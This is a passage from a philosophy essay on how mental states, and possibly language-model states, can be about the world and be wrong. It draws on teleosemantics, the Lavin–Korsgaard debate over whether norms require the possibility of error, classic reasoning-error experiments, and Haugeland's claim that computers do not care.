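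He found it in learning. When the man learned the word as a boy, his teacher showed him deer at close range and corrected him, so that D occurred only when a deer was there. D got its meaning during those lessons, so the man is wrong when a distant cow triggers it years later. Jerry Fodor objected that a distant cow would have triggered D during the lessons too, if one had wandered past. D therefore already carried the information "deer or distant cow", even though the teacher had never shown the boy a distant cow.

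Dretske's later account, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), gives learning a different role. Suppose a young jay has a brain state that occurs whenever it sees a monarch butterfly. The jay eats a monarch and gets sick. The sickness connects the state to turning away, and the connection forms *because* the state occurs when the jay sees monarchs. Dretske would say that the state now has the function of indicating them. When a viceroy, which looks much the same, triggers the state, the state fails to perform the function it acquired through learning. The state has this function because of the jay's own history, whereas the coin detector gets its function from the machine's owner.

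But the jay's state correlates even more reliably with a pattern of orange and black than with monarchs. If learning recruited the state to indicate the pattern, the jay makes no mistake about the viceroy, which does have the pattern. On Dretske's account the state has a function, but it is hard to say whether that function is to indicate monarchs or the pattern.

### Fodor on dependence

Fodor did without functions. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he proposed that a wrong cause depends on the right one, and not the other way round, a relation called asymmetric dependence. If the man uses binoculars, distant cows stop causing D but deer still cause it. If deer stop causing D because he no longer responds to their outline, distant cows stop causing it too, because they caused it only by having that outline. The cows' effect on him therefore depends on the deer's, so D means *deer*.

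The result depends on how one breaks the link. Suppose that deer had evolved to look like hedgehogs. They would no longer cause D, but distant cows, which look as they always did, still would. Fodor needs a reason to set this case aside. Saying that D is the man's state for recognising deer, and that cows trigger it only when he mistakes them for deer, would assume what Fodor set out to explain. He thought he didn't have to explain why the one link depends on the other, as long as it does.

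### Millikan and the frog

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres in the frog's eye that respond to such things. The frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly, though the pellet does it no good.

Ruth Millikan, in work from 1984 onwards, focuses on what uses the frog's signal (the tongue and stomach) rather than what produces it (the eye and brain). Snapping in response to the signal helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, and those occasions explain why frogs have the signal today. So it means that there is food there. When a pellet sets it off, the signal is false, even if the frog's eyes are working perfectly. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a similar example with a speck of dirt. He adds that for Millikan a function is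 not enough for meaning, since a heart has a function but is not about anything. The signal must do its job by corresponding to how things are, as a bee's dance does when it sends other bees to the nectar.

Her account also allows a signal to be false most of the time. A beaver slaps the water with its tail and the other beavers dive. Even if ninety-five slaps in a hundred are false alarms, a slap still means danger, because the other five made slapping worthwhile. No theory that bases a signal's meaning on its usual cause could give that result.

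Fodor replied that selection can't settle what the frog's signal is about. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark things that moved past them were flies, so frogs that snapped at small dark moving things were also snapping at flies. He thought the signal could equally well be described as being about small dark moving things, in which case snapping at the pellet is no mistake. Millikan can answer that a thing's smallness and darkness don't nourish the frog. Karen Neander, who also explained content by function, looked instead at what the frog's visual system can pick out, and concluded that the signal is about small dark moving things.

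Philosophers who explain error by function disagree about whether the frog makes a mistake, but they agree that some fact about its history decides this and that the frog's own attitude to pellets is irrelevant.

### Could a whole species be wrong?

Haugeland thought that biological function could not provide enough room for error. He could allow that one of the insect-eating birds in his example malfunctions, say because it has a damaged eye. But if all the healthy birds reject yellow butterflies, he thought nothing in biology could make the whole species wrong to do so.

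A teleosemanticist can reply that function depends on what helped the animal's ancestors, not on what healthy animals do now. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. For their ancestors this was the sea, which is brighter at night than the land behind the beach. On a beach with hotels behind it, hatchlings with good eyes crawl inland towards the lights. If every nesting beach had hotels behind it, the whole species would go the wrong way, and it would still be the wrong way because crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon helped their ancestors by leading them to the sea.

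This answers the objection as Haugeland put it, but it doesn't show that a species could *always* have been wrong, since turtles that never reached the sea would have left no descendants. People do seem to have always been wrong in some of their beliefs. Those who thought that foul air caused cholera, for example, were wrong about every case. A teleosemanticist will say that such a belief combines simpler ideas, such as air and illness, which have been useful on their own. The combination doesn't need its own history of success, just as a new sentence doesn't. Even "phlogiston" could get its meaning this way, as "the stuff that burning things give off".

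Haugeland could point out that a turtle on the road will never discover that it misjudged the light. But he also relied on standards to rule out disjunctive readings, and the turtles' history seems to rule out "sea or hotel" without any turtle holding a standard. History is less helpful with his butterflies, where the choice is between "yellow" and "poisonous". The case for requiring standards is therefore weaker than he thought, though the disagreement about the frog still gives it some support.

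### What training selects for

A neural network doesn't have offspring, but it has a history in which some internal states were kept because of what they did. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next, start out more or less random. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After many such changes, the network is left with the states that helped it predict.

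It is less clear what those states are supposed to do. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary network, SmartCredit, which gives Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting the weights to bring its scores closer to those human assessors had given. With other training data, the same program might have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

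Suppose the assessors had been unfair to people from Lucie's part of town, and that she would have repaid the loan. The network's score misrepresents her if its function is to track who will repay, but the network has performed its function if that function is to give the score an assessor would have given. This is the disjunction problem again, with a bank's training data in place of the valley.

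Language models raise the same question because developers train them in several ways. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence about the myth that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye.

| What training compares the answer with | If the model repeats the myth | If the model denies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next words of a web page that repeats the myth | Training favours it | Training disfavours it |
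| The verdict of a rater who believes the myth | Training favours it | Training disfavours it |
| The verdict of a rater who looks it up | Training disfavours it | Training favours it |
| A checked list of true answers | Training disfavours it | Training favours it |

A model that has learned only to predict text does not malfunction when it repeats the myth where most writers would. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued on similar grounds in 2021 that such training could not make a model's outputs meaningful, because the training concerns relations between words. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his position.

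### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. Somebody who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of shapes and find more shapes, but will never learn which of them means "horse". Language models work with vectors (long lists of numbers) but seem to be in the same position. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a brilliant octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies in their place. It can send the signal for "coconut" at the right moment without connecting it to coconuts.

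Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can connect a model's states to the world. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and hold that only *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, matters here. In the final version (2026), they take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

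They think text is enough to meet the first condition. People write about the world they live in, and what they write varies with how things are. The route from a city to a model's states is long and passes through many writers, but most people know about quarks and ancient cities only through such routes. But a model trained only on text, unlike a person, has no shorter route to anything.

For the second condition they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training in which developers adjust a model to be helpful, harmless and accurate. Suppose that one internal state of a model varies with whether a city is north or south of the equator. The model gives more true answers about the seasons when this state influences them. If training rewards true answers, it will strengthen that influence because the state carries information about where cities are. On this account, the state has the function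 of carrying that information. If it places Lima in the north, it misrepresents Lima, however anyone interprets the answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning, especially in narrow domains with formal rules. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves may have states with the function of tracking the board, and such a state would be wrong if it registered a white piece as black. An Othello position is at least something other than a pattern of words, though many people would hesitate to call it part of the world.

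On this view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that takes in pictures might still track only patterns of pixels, and a language model doesn't gain new powers of reference just by being connected to a robot that carries out its commands. It would gain them if training strengthened its states because they helped the robot succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is now happening in systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements.

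Coelho Mollo and Millière claim nothing about understanding, and they explicitly do not attribute to these models any knowledge of what they mean or any conception of truth. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. It would achieve quite a lot in a dispute with Haugeland, because it would make a machine capable of being wrong.

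### Whose success is it?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and escape, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. On his view, the models' connection to the world derives from human raters. The internal state that places Lima in the south survived training because raters approved of the answers it produced. If they had all believed that Lima was in the north, a different state would have survived.

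The objection can't rest only on the fact that people do the selecting. Shepherds bred sheepdogs by keeping the pups that worked well, yet a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep, not the shepherd's opinion of it. But a shepherd could see whether the sheep had gone into the pen, whereas a rater may be unable to tell whether an answer about medieval Bulgarian law is true and may reward one that only sounds confident, in which case training selects for sounding confident.

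So whether a language model's states have the function of tracking the truth probably depends on the subject. They may have that function where raters check the facts, or where developers replace the rater with an automatic test, such as running a program to see whether it works. On other subjects, their function may only be to please raters.

Grindrod has a different objection to the 2023 version of the argument. He says that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and that models such as GPT-3 produced impressive text without it, so it would be odd if meaning depended on it. He also imagines training a model on an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would predict that language very well, even though there would be nothing for its states to be about.

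His artificial language shows that good prediction does not guarantee aboutness. It doesn't show that a model trained on human text has no states that track the world, because human text gives a model something to track and an uninterpreted language does not. It is also not so odd for a late change to give an old part a new function. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal flew with them, and the change that made them useful for flight need not have been the largest in their history. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that, since they first wrote, fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do.

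Others think the argument proves too much. In an online reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide them to success, and asks what the difference is. A teleosemanticist may have to say that there is no difference in kind. A controller that holds a tank at 60 degrees can misrepresent the temperature if tuning gave one of its internal states the function of tracking that temperature. Teleosemanticists never meant misrepresentation to require a mind, though this result will seem absurd to anyone who expects it to.

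### Words that already have a meaning

Even if all these arguments about internal states fail, a model's sentences could still mean something because they are in English. Grindrod defends this view. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned", it hasn't used a sentence. He asks whether a language model is more like the ant or more like an ordinary speaker, and thinks theories of linguistic meaning can answer this even if the model has no mental states.

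One of the theories Grindrod uses comes from Gareth Evans, who held that a name belongs to a practice. Some people, the *producers*, deal directly with the thing named and can add to what the community knows about it. Others, the *consumers*, only pick up the information in circulation. Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to talk about him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have stored the information that goes with the names and can use it flexibly, but they depend on people to keep the names attached to things. He admits that Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but he drops that condition.

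His other theory is Millikan's account of language, in which words have functions for the same sort of reason that frogs' signals do. People keep using a word in a certain way because the responses it gets are useful to both speaker and hearer. A new use has the word's meaning if this history helps explain why the word has appeared again. Grindrod argues that this history helps explain a model's output, though not the ant's marks, because the model learned from a vast record of words performing their functions. He doesn't extend this argument to a program that only chooses the most likely word to follow the last one, since such a program picks up too little of why people use the words they do.

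*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) connects this idea with the vector grounding argument. People's practice of referring to things has left traces in how words relate to one another, and training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. The paper argues that if a model refers to anything, it does so through relations formed in this way.

The usual objection is that a speaker's intentions decide what her words mean. "I'll meet you at the bank" could be about a river or about money, depending on what she had in mind. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* extends the point to all language, because any expression has many possible interpretations, and concludes that models lack the attitudes their outputs would need to be meaningful. Grindrod replies that something else might determine the meaning, such as how the conversation continues. If the next sentence is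 about opening an account, the bank is not a river bank. He concedes that words like "that" are harder, because people often fix their reference by pointing or by looking at something, and a model may have no access to either. He suggests that intentions may be only one way for words to get their meaning, and that a model's words may get theirs in another way.

On Grindrod's view, a model can easily produce a false sentence. "Lima is in the northern hemisphere" is false whoever or whatever produces it. But if the sentence gets its meaning only from the practices of English speakers, the model can produce it without having any internal state that misrepresents Lima. To show that the model itself misrepresents something, one still has to show that it has states whose function is to track the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière try to do.

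If they are right even about a few subjects, some machines can misrepresent, and a teleosemanticist will deny that a machine needs anything more to have states about the world. Haugeland held that a standard excludes something only if somebody upholds it. But a hatchling's signal is supposed to correspond to the sea, though no turtle has ever upheld that standard, and training could set a standard for a network's states in the same way. If the network holds contradictory beliefs, it is functioning badly as a believer, and its developers may want to improve it. A network that checked its findings against one another and gave up assumptions that kept failing might well make fewer mistakes about Lima, but on this view its earlier mistakes were already about Lima.

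## Whether every thinker must be able to break the norms of thought

Suppose that developers improved a neural network until it could not contradict itself. Some philosophers think that someone is subject to a norm only if she can violate it, so they would say that the norm against contradiction no longer applied to the network. If they are right, and if having beliefs involves being subject to norms of rationality, the improvements would leave the network with no beliefs.

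In *The Error Condition*, Fix explains why this principle is attractive. If fruit fell faster than a formulation of the law of gravity allowed, the formulation would be false. But a man who drives on the left along Route 66 breaks American traffic law without falsifying it. A law that nobody could break therefore looks like a description of what happens rather than a norm.

### Lavin against Korsgaard

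Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguished several readings of the principle, which Fix quotes and discusses. The readings concern action, but each has a counterpart for belief.

Suppose a woman wants to catch a train and has to leave the house at half past eight to do so. The norm is that she should take the means to her ends. On what Lavin calls the *logical* reading, this norm applies to her only if some action, such as staying in bed, would violate it. On the *imperatival* reading, she must also be able to stay in bed. The weak version of that reading allows any explanation for her staying there, so it is enough if she could misread the timetable. The strong version requires that she could make a practical error. She must be able to know when the train leaves, want to catch it, and still not get up.

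For the norm against contradiction, the logical reading requires only that some pair of beliefs would violate the norm if a thinker held both, while the imperatival reading requires that she could actually hold both.

Lavin's main target was Christine Korsgaard, who holds that there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong, and that even a perfectly rational will must be able to resist reason. Lavin thought many writers on practical reason assumed something like this, but only Korsgaard had argued for it.

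He had two objections. The first is that being able to act partly consists in being able to follow principles such as taking the means to one's ends. If it consisted just as much in being able to violate them, nothing about being an agent would favour following them. Fix develops this into a regress. Suppose the woman has both the power to comply and the power to violate, and asks which to use. Whatever the answer, she can ask whether to comply with it or violate it, so she never reaches a norm that tells her what to do.

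The other objection concerns perfect rationality, which Lavin thinks a person could achieve. A man who has never stolen anything but would steal if he were poor is honest partly by luck. Lavin argues that if someone's good conduct is no accident, there can be no circumstance in which she, as she now is, would go wrong, so she cannot go wrong. The imperatival reading implies that no norm applies to such a person, which seems odd. Lavin therefore accepts only the logical reading. He agrees that each kind of practical thought has its own characteristic defect, but it does not follow that everyone who thinks in that way must be capable of the defect.

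Fix thinks that both sides wrongly treat error as something an agent *does*. A person who can walk can also trip, unlike a rock or a goldfish, but tripping is something that can happen when she walks, not a second skill. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle's remark that being able to spell is a competence, whereas being able to misspell is only a liability. So Korsgaard can say that errors must be possible without giving anyone a power to commit them, which avoids the regress.

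Fix also defends the strong imperatival reading, after revising it to concern what can happen. In his example, a perfect agent builds an enormous sandcastle further back than the sea has ever reached, but an undiscovered underwater volcano erupts and a wave washes the castle away. Fix thinks such failures are possible for any human being, however rational, because nobody controls or knows everything that their success depends on.

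The distinction between doing and happening is a good one, but the sandcastle doesn't show what Fix needs. The builder has failed, yet it is hard to name a norm he has violated, since he did everything he should have done. Likewise, a careful doctor with misleading evidence can misrepresent her patient's illness without violating any norm. Fix could add that a stroke in the middle of a calculation might leave even a perfect reasoner with contradictory beliefs, but it would be natural to say that the stroke had stopped her from being a perfect reasoner. So Lavin's objection from perfect rationality still counts against the claim that every thinker must be able to violate the norms of thought.

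### Reasoners who cannot go wrong

Never making a mistake is different from being unable to make one. A clerk who adds up columns of figures for forty years without an error may be proud of it, because she could have forgotten to carry a one. The norms of arithmetic clearly apply to her. It is harder to say whether they would apply to an angelic clerk whose nature rules out mistakes.

When the angelic clerk adds 36 and 18, she gets 54. Fix uses the same numbers to make a point about capacities in general: 54 is correct if someone is adding, and 2 is correct if she is dividing. So 2 would be the wrong answer for the clerk because she is adding, and it doesn't seem to matter whether she could have given it.

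A defender of the principle could ask what makes it true that she is adding. If she can't go wrong, perhaps "adding" is only a name for whatever she does. This would be a serious worry if her own answers were the only evidence. But suppose she also marks children's homework, and puts a cross beside 2. She can recognise a violation and insists that it be corrected, although she can't commit one herself. That is nearly everything Haugeland wanted from someone who upholds a standard. The standard doesn't depend on whether the answers in his excluded zone would come from the clerk or from the children.

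A perfect reasoner can have false beliefs if her evidence misleads her. An omniscient being, by contrast, believes every truth and no falsehood, and theologians usually add that this could not have been otherwise. Haugeland's argument begins from the claim that a state is about something only if it can be right or wrong in a way that depends on that thing. Does an omniscient being then have beliefs about icebergs? It believes that a certain iceberg is melting. If the iceberg were not melting, what it now believes would be false, but the being would believe something else. Whether it holds this belief therefore depends entirely on whether the iceberg is melting, yet it could never hold the belief falsely.

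The disjunction problem doesn't arise for such a being either. If the man in the valley were omniscient, he would never call a distant cow a deer, and we would have no reason to suggest he meant anything but deer.

An omniscient being is a harder case for Haugeland's requirement that breakdown be possible, because it knows which standards work and so has nothing to risk. Haugeland would have to deny that it has thoughts, or restrict his requirement to creatures that have to find things out. The restriction is reasonable, and he was writing about people. But the requirement would then concern how limited creatures manage to think about the world, and it would no longer follow from what thinking is.

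Kant considered a similar case in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A holy will, such as God's, would act according to the moral law by nature. Kant says that no imperatives hold for it and that "ought" is out of place, but he doesn't conclude that the law fails to apply. An imperative is how the law appears to a being that might not follow it. So Korsgaard is right that imperatives are for beings who may or may not follow them, but this doesn't show that a standard applies only to such beings.

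Kant also uses "ought" when he writes about logic. Tolley (2006) observes that most contemporary interpreters accept, with little comment, the view that Kant's logical laws are norms for thinking, which Tolley calls the "normative interpretation". If Kant's treatment of the holy will applies to logic too, "you ought not to contradict yourself" is suitable advice for people because they sometimes contradict themselves. A thinker that couldn't contradict itself wouldn't need this advice, but its thoughts would still meet the standard.

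### Thoughts that cannot be false

Some thoughts are infallible although their thinkers are not. Whenever a woman thinks "I am thinking", she is right, because having the thought makes it true. The thought would still be false if she weren't thinking. Most people stop thinking for several hours a night while they sleep, but they can't have the thought during those hours.

"I am thinking" cannot be false when someone thinks it, so, like "seven is prime", it is a reason not to require that each individual state be capable of being false. But the woman can misapply the idea of thinking elsewhere. She can believe that she was thinking about her tax return at four o'clock when she was asleep, or wrongly say that her husband is thinking when he is just staring at the garden.

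A creature whose only thought was ever "I am thinking" would be a stranger case. It would have one state, present whenever it had any state at all, and nothing would make this a thought about thinking rather than about existing or being warm. Its trouble would be the lack of any contrast between cases in which the idea applies and cases in which it doesn't. Being able to make mistakes is only one way to have such contrasts. The omniscient being has plenty of them, since it believes that some animals are deer and others are not.

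### If nobody could be irrational

The strict view of rationality has the opposite problem, because it risks implying that no thinker can go wrong. Lindeman describes the general form of this objection to constitutivism, the view that the norms for a thing come from the kind of thing it is. If a thing must meet a standard to belong to a kind, nothing of that kind can violate the standard.

Jackman argues in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* that if rationality is constitutive of belief, irrational sets of beliefs are as impossible as illegal moves in chess. Yet people criticise one another for being irrational all the time. Haugeland held that an illegal chess move is conceivable but not possible, and Jackman thinks he sometimes sounds ready to say the same about irrational sets of beliefs. Jackman replies that this distinction doesn't help, because nearly everyone's actual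 beliefs contain inconsistencies, and what is actual must be possible.

Suppose a councillor says that taxes should fall, spending should rise and the budget must balance. When his opponent accuses him of inconsistency, he replies that nobody can have inconsistent beliefs, so he can't believe all three. Nobody would accept this reply. And if inconsistency really were impossible, then by Korsgaard's principle consistency would be a fact about his beliefs rather than a norm for them.

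The usual reply is that rationality constrains a person's beliefs as a whole. Dennett's bars were still visible when a quarter of the dots were wrong. According to the introduction to Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), Davidson also let an interpreter attribute some false beliefs and very limited contradictions, as long as the speaker's beliefs were largely true and coherent. He later treated truth and coherence as separate demands, because they can conflict. If the man in the valley gets out his camera and whispers about antlers while looking at a cow, his neighbour can make sense of him only by assuming he has a false belief.

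Fix's example of walking suggests why this is more than a looser version of the strict view. A woman who stumbles on her way to the shop has still walked there, imperfectly. Stumbling requires being able to walk, and someone who only ever fell over would not count as able to walk. In the same way, a person has to be able to reason in order to contradict herself. Having that ability is constitutive of being a believer, and the norm concerns how well she exercises it. So the councillor can be a believer because he can generally see what follows from what, and still be at fault because he has failed to see it on this occasion.

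### Four cards and a bank teller

Psychologists have found errors of reasoning that most people make. In 1966 Peter Wason described a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. In a common version the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

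The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it. In 1970 Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason put together the results of four experiments of this kind, with 128 people in all. In terms of the cards above, these were their choices:

| Cards chosen | Number of people | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E and 4 | 59 | 46% |
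| E only | 42 | 33% |
| E, 4 and 7 | 9 | 7% |
| E and 7 (correct) | 5 | 4% |
| Other choices | 13 | 10% |

A charitable interpreter will look for another belief that makes sense of these answers. Perhaps people take the rule to work in both directions, so that an even number also requires a vowel. But on that reading any of the four cards could break the rule, and someone who chose E and 4 would still have left out two.

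People do much better when the rule is about something familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 students in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old, and 29 students correctly chose the beer and the 16-year-old. This rule has the same logical form as the one about letters and numbers. So most people seem able to find what would break a rule of this form, but they don't always use that ability when the rule is about vowels.

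The other finding, from a 1983 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, concerns probability. They described Linda to 142 students as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first.

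Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer was sensible. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent of a group of 75 still made the mistake. Asking about numbers of people had a larger effect. In a similar problem about heart attacks, 65 per cent of students made the mistake when asked what percentage of men fitted each description, but only 25 per cent when asked how many men out of a hundred did.

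These results count against the strict view that irrational belief is impossible. A defender of that view could say that the students had no belief about probability, only about how well a description suited Linda. But many of the students would admit their mistake once somebody explained it, and the strict view implies that they hadn't made one.

The figure of 85 per cent is the share of students who got this one question wrong, so it doesn't show that any of them would get most questions wrong. The students understood the description, knew what bank tellers were and could see that Linda sounded like a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had to assume all this to call the answer an error. If a student had also said that Linda was not a person, they would have had no reason to think he had made a mistake about probability. So the experiments show that people can make common, predictable mistakes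 and still have beliefs, when they otherwise show a great deal of ordinary good sense. They don't show how much of that good sense a person could lose before he no longer had beliefs to interpret, because none of the students came close to losing that much.

The predictability of these errors is awkward for Dennett, though, because he compares irrational behaviour to random noise over a pattern, and these errors follow a pattern too. An interpreter who knows that people judge probability by resemblance will predict their answers about Linda better than one who expects ideal rationality. Dennett can keep his view by allowing interpreters to use such knowledge, but then the pattern that makes someone a believer isn't exactly the pattern of rational thought.

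### Failing to live up to a belief

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he knew the correct answer about Linda, but that something in his head kept shouting that she couldn't be just a bank teller. In *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, Bilgrami (2010) holds that "belief" and "desire" are ambiguous between *dispositions*, which are tendencies to do things, and *commitments*, which are states a person ought to live up to. A smoker may desire a cigarette in the sense that she has an urge for one, or in the sense that she thinks she should smoke. If both are true, she has two desires. In these terms, Gould was committed to the rule of probability but disposed to break it.

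Failure affects dispositions and commitments differently. If sugar doesn't dissolve in warm water under suitable conditions, we have reason to doubt that it was soluble. But a man can be committed to helping the poor and repeatedly fail to do anything about it. Beliefs are commitments in the same sense. Someone who believes that there is a table in front of him ought to believe that there is *something* in front of him, and that he will hurt himself if he runs into it, whether or not he has thought of either.

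In "Norm and Failure in Mind and Meaning", his paper in the Argumenta collection, Bilgrami argues that a man who is committed to helping the poor but fails to do so has further dispositions that a man who never cared about them lacks. He tends to feel guilty about his failures, criticise himself and try to do better.

Bilgrami attributes this view to Wittgenstein and thinks it describes failure better than Davidson's view, on which beliefs are dispositions subject to principles such as consistency. Suppose a woman believes that her train leaves at nine, but is distracted and says yes when somebody asks whether it leaves at ten. According to Bilgrami, Davidson could tell her only that she is inconsistent and must give up either the belief or the "yes". The right advice is to withdraw the "yes", because only the belief was a commitment. This isn't quite fair to Davidson, who could also advise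 her to withdraw the "yes", because a distracted answer expresses no lasting disposition. Bilgrami's account has a clearer advantage with the man who does nothing for the poor, since it is hard to say what his desire consists in on a dispositional account.

Bilgrami also helps explain which inconsistencies an interpreter can accept. He describes a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is anxious about it. He thinks she is right about having that belief, but that she also believes, without being aware of it, that she may be ill. It isn't uncharitable to attribute both beliefs to her, because there is an explanation of how she can hold them together. People may also keep two beliefs apart and never compare them, as the councillor might with his beliefs about taxes and spending. But an interpreter can't accept a blatant contradiction that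 has no explanation. The woman who sunbathes while insisting that it is pouring is a hopeless case because she is fully aware of both claims, and nothing explains why she doesn't notice that they conflict.

Bilgrami holds that a norm exists only if it is possible to fail to meet it, and he concludes that the mind is entirely normative, since people can fail to live up to their beliefs, desires and intentions. He says that if we were "monsters of rationality and goodness", we would not have the concepts of rationality and morality. That may be true, but having the concept of a norm is different from being subject to it. If the angelic clerk hadn't met any children, she might never have thought about the norms of addition, but her sums would still have been correct.

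Bilgrami's own account also limits failure. The man who neglects the poor can be committed to helping them even if he fails to for years, but not if he never feels guilty and never tries to do better. On Bilgrami's view, people can hold beliefs that they fail to live up to, but nobody can be committed to something and be entirely untroubled by every failure. This strict condition is much easier to accept than the one it replaces, that nobody has inconsistent beliefs.

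Bilgrami then finds an exception to his principle in the intention to mean something by one's words. A man points at a rope on a path and tells his friend, "That's a snake." He is wrong about the rope and fails to tell his friend the truth, but he succeeds in meaning that there is a snake. In another example, somebody says "I am going towndown". He fails to make the sounds he intended, but he still means that he is going downtown, and his hearers understand him. Bilgrami concludes that such intentions cannot fail, because forming the intention and fulfilling it are a single act. So meaning, in this sense, is not normative, although the mind is. He restricts this claim to what an individual means, and allows that people can fail to use a word as the dictionary defines it.

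He calls these intentions a limiting case of intention. Like "I am thinking", they can't fail, but they belong to someone who fails in many other ways. They also make one kind of failure possible. If the man with the rope had not succeeded in meaning that there was a snake, he would have said nothing false.

### Which requirements survive

Two versions of the failure requirement are too strong. Some intentional states cannot be false, since nobody can think falsely that she is thinking. And nobody has shown that every possible thinker must be able to break the norms of thought, since the angelic clerk can uphold the norms of addition without being able to break them. Likewise, if an omniscient being is possible, not every possible thinker must be able to misrepresent things.

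Lavin's logical reading still holds. There must be something that would count as a violation if a thinker did it, and what counts as a violation must not depend on what she happens to do. Otherwise no answer of hers would be correct, and nothing would distinguish her thinking that the animal is a deer from her thinking anything else. Haugeland can still require that she be able to recognise a violation, but he needs a separate argument for that.

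Creatures that aren't omniscient can actually fail, and it would be hard to make one that never held inconsistent beliefs, because checking beliefs for consistency can take too much computation. A truth table has to cover every combination of truth and falsity for the simple statements in those beliefs, and 138 simple statements have about 3 × 10^41 combinations. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even that computer would need longer than the age of the universe to check them all. There are faster methods, but no known method is quick in every case, and a person has far more than 138 beliefs.

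Developers probably could not make a network that had as many beliefs as a person, on as many subjects, and never contradicted itself. If they did, its consistency would not be a reason to deny that it had beliefs.

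## Whether a machine can be committed to a standard

A network that never contradicted itself might still not care whether it did. Haugeland thought that no computer cares about anything. He argued in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that nothing matters to a computer, and in the 2006 interview that a computer can't refuse to run its program. Commitment involves both insisting on a standard and being prepared to give it up, so if either argument is sound, computers are not committed to anything.

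### Nothing matters to a computer

In his 1979 essay, Haugeland asks what a machine would need to understand English. One example is "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammatically, "it" could refer to the bathtub, but readers know that people put wet coats where they can drip. Other passages make sense only to someone who follows a whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, includes Haugeland's story of Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then breaks loose, and he falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Readers have to infer that Khoja is confused, because the story never mentions it.

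Understanding Haugeland's last examples takes something besides knowledge. In one, a dog frightened his friend's tame rat, which ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans in front of passers-by and pulled it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. To choose correctly, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that only someone with a sense of self that matters to her, and that events can compromise, could understand embarrassment. Because computers "don't give a damn", he thought, they have no such sense.

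If this was a prediction that computers would translate such stories badly, it has failed. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) accepts that language models appear to meet every condition in the essay except the last. ChatGPT told him that the raincoat was wet and explained why the sentence would be confusing if "it" were the bathtub. Models have also beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that uses ambiguous sentences like this one.

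A defender of Haugeland can say, probably correctly, that a model finds the right word for "sheepish" because it learned from text by people who had been embarrassed. But then a good translation is no longer evidence that the translator has a sense of self, so we need some other way to find out whether anything matters to a machine.

In 1979 Haugeland wrote that machines "(at present)" lack a personality, and that therefore nothing can really matter to them. He still allowed that a later machine might be different.

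### Is care an extra ingredient?

Lemelin uses the term *additive* for the view that a language model already has most of what understanding takes, and that engineers might one day add the care it lacks. He takes the term from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who used it for theories of rationality. Ward explains in *Transformative Embodied Cognition* that additive theories treat reason as a separate layer on top of the abilities people use to get around in the world. Boyle prefers a *transformative* theory, on which being rational changes what perception is. On this theory, a person's seeing and a dog's seeing have a common structure but are different abilities.

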